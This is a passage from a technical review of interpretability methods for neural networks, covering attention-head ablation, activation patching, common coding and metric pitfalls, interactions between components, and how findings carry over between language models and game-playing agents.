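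About 90 per cent of the heads gave the empty block less than 1 per cent of their attention. Zhu and colleagues took the 5 per cent of heads that attended to it most and set their attention weights on the block to zero, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. In the largest model, this moved the activity 78 per cent of the way from direct mode to reasoning mode. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads moved it 3 per cent of the way.

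They also patched one head at a time, copying its activity from the trained model into the original one. In the largest model, patching a single head reproduced 44 per cent of the shift that training had caused. This head gave 25.2 per cent of its attention to the block, placing it in the top 0.2 per cent of heads by that measure. In each of the three model sizes, the three heads with the largest patching effects were in the top 5 per cent by attention to the block.

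Gupta and colleagues measured how concentrated attention was, regardless of where it went, while Zhu and colleagues measured attention to the block, the only part of the prompt that differed between the two modes. Any head that reads this difference directly has to attend to the block. For a Breakout agent with an attention layer, attention to the bricks is therefore likely to be a better guide to a head's influence than entropy. Zhu and colleagues found that the most influential heads attended strongly to the block, but this does not show that every head with strong attention to it was influential.

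### Moving the effect of training between networks

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a change inside the network caused the benefit of training. Using only the original model, they found the eight directions in each layer's activity that best separated the two modes. While the trained model solved problems, they replaced its activity along these directions with the original model's values for the same text. They also did the reverse, putting the trained model's values into the original model.

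| Largest model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.189 |
| Trained | 0.411 |
| Trained, with the original's activity patched in | 0.244 |
| Original, with the trained model's activity patched in | 0.300 |

The first patch removed 75 per cent of the gain from training ((0.411 − 0.244)/(0.411 − 0.189)), and the reverse patch transferred 50 per cent. Patching the eight directions in which the activity varied most removed 22 per cent and transferred 25 per cent, so the result depends on which directions the researchers choose. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because the test used 90 problems with two attempts each.

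The Breakout chain lacks this kind of evidence, which links a training choice to an internal change and then shows that reversing the internal change undoes much of the effect. Beylier and colleagues' agents are less suited to the method because they started from different random weights, so their units need not correspond. A researcher could instead train one DQN agent for a while, copy it, and continue training the copies with different buffer sizes. If the copies' units still corresponded, patching brick-related activity from the small-buffer copy into the large-buffer copy would show how much of the fragility passes through that activity.

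### Ablating the wrong thing

A mistake in the code can make an ablation meaningless. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports such an error, found while checking an existing program for GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. An attention layer combines its heads' outputs in a final step, the output projection. The program zeroed part of the layer's output after this step, when every number was already a mixture of the heads' outputs.

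Suppose two heads output 2 and 4, and the projection computes their sum and their difference:

| Intervention | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | −2 |
| Zero Head 1 before the projection | 4 | −4 |
| Zero the first number after the projection | 0 | −2 |

Only the intervention before the projection removes Head 1. The other intervention removes part of both heads but leaves Head 1's contribution to the difference in place.

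Huang compared the two versions on a task where the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the text. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. A simple check would be to confirm that an ablation changes the intended head's values and nothing else at that point.

The measured effect of an ablation also depends on the metric. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying examples right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing many answers. On arithmetic it got none right, so its accuracy could not fall further. Huang therefore used the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. For a Pong agent that wins every game, researchers can avoid a similar problem by measuring changes in its action probabilities as well as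 its score.

Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. It was less clear that these heads were specific to copying, because ablating them did not affect copying significantly more than arithmetic (p = 0.078), and a larger repeat gave a weaker result (p = 0.274). In Breakout, a similar control would be to check whether ablating "brick units" harms the agent more than ablating random units does, and whether it harms responses to the bricks more than responses to the ball.

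Huang set heads to zero, a value the model may never have produced in training. The model's reaction to this unfamiliar value could account for part of the effect. Huang suggested using average activity or activity from other examples instead, but did not test either.

### When components depend on each other

Even a correct intervention can give a misleading score if the component's effect depends on the rest of the network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem by comparing two directions of patching. Noising puts a component's altered value into the original run and measures what the network loses. Denoising puts its original value into the altered run and measures what the network regains. The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect.

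Suppose units A and B are both 1 on the original screen and 0 on the altered one:

| Output | Noising effect of A | Denoising effect of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if either unit is 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 only if both units are 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If either of two units, A or B, is enough to produce a behavior, noising A alone has no effect because B is sufficient. If both units are necessary, restoring A alone has no effect. The two methods agree only when the units' effects add.

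Vaidyanathan and colleagues found large interactions in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. One head had a denoising effect of 2.575, ranking first of 144 heads, but a noising effect of only 0.294, ranking twelfth. Four backup heads also ranked much lower by noising. Denoising alone was not enough either, because it showed almost no effect for several heads that help only when other heads are active.

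Scores for single heads also did not predict what groups of heads do. Ablating the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, because this also removed the other 118, which pushed the model towards the wrong name when only the 26 were ablated.

The 2026 mathematical paper *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves that patching and ablation can disagree even in a simple model. When the model has two or more components, patching any one of them can be enough to flip a decision even though ablating any one is not.

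Interactions tend to be smaller when the original and altered inputs are similar. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed one word from singular to plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). With less similar sentences, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in a larger model. For Breakout, this is a reason to start with a small change in the bricks' shade and increase it in steps.

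Interactions also disappear when everything after the patched component is linear. In the standard Atari network, a linear output layer maps the 512-unit layer to the action values or logits, so the effects of patching those units add up. This does not hold for earlier layers or for the game score, where a small change in action values can make the agent choose a different move and change the rest of the game.

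### Whether findings carry over to other networks

The Sokoban results carry over well between networks of the same design. Taufeeque and colleagues studied four more DRC networks with different random seeds and found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four extended routes in the same way as the original, and most had the same pattern of suppression between competing directions. The mechanism was in differently numbered channels in each network, so its exact location does not carry over.

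There is less evidence for other designs. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet (a deep convolutional network without the DRC's recurrent memory) and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that other networks, such as transformers, may learn a different algorithm. Both studies examine how an agent plans, so they do not show whether PPO and DQN would produce different mechanisms in the same network.

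Related models can even share the location of a mechanism. Head 19 in layer 18 had the largest patching effect in both the 8-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The smallest model has fewer layers and heads, and its most influential head was elsewhere.

The reliability of a method can also change from one network to another. Patching every component takes many runs, so researchers sometimes use attribution patching, which estimates each effect from a gradient:

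estimated effect = (h_original − h_altered) · ∂y/∂h

Here h is the component's activity, and the slope comes from the altered run. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares this estimate with real patching in two robot-control models. In GR00T N1.7, the two had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, the estimate did not match the size of the effects and understated them more in later layers. A researcher comparing agents with different networks could therefore mistake an error in the estimate for a difference between the agents, unless they check a sample of components in each network with real patching.
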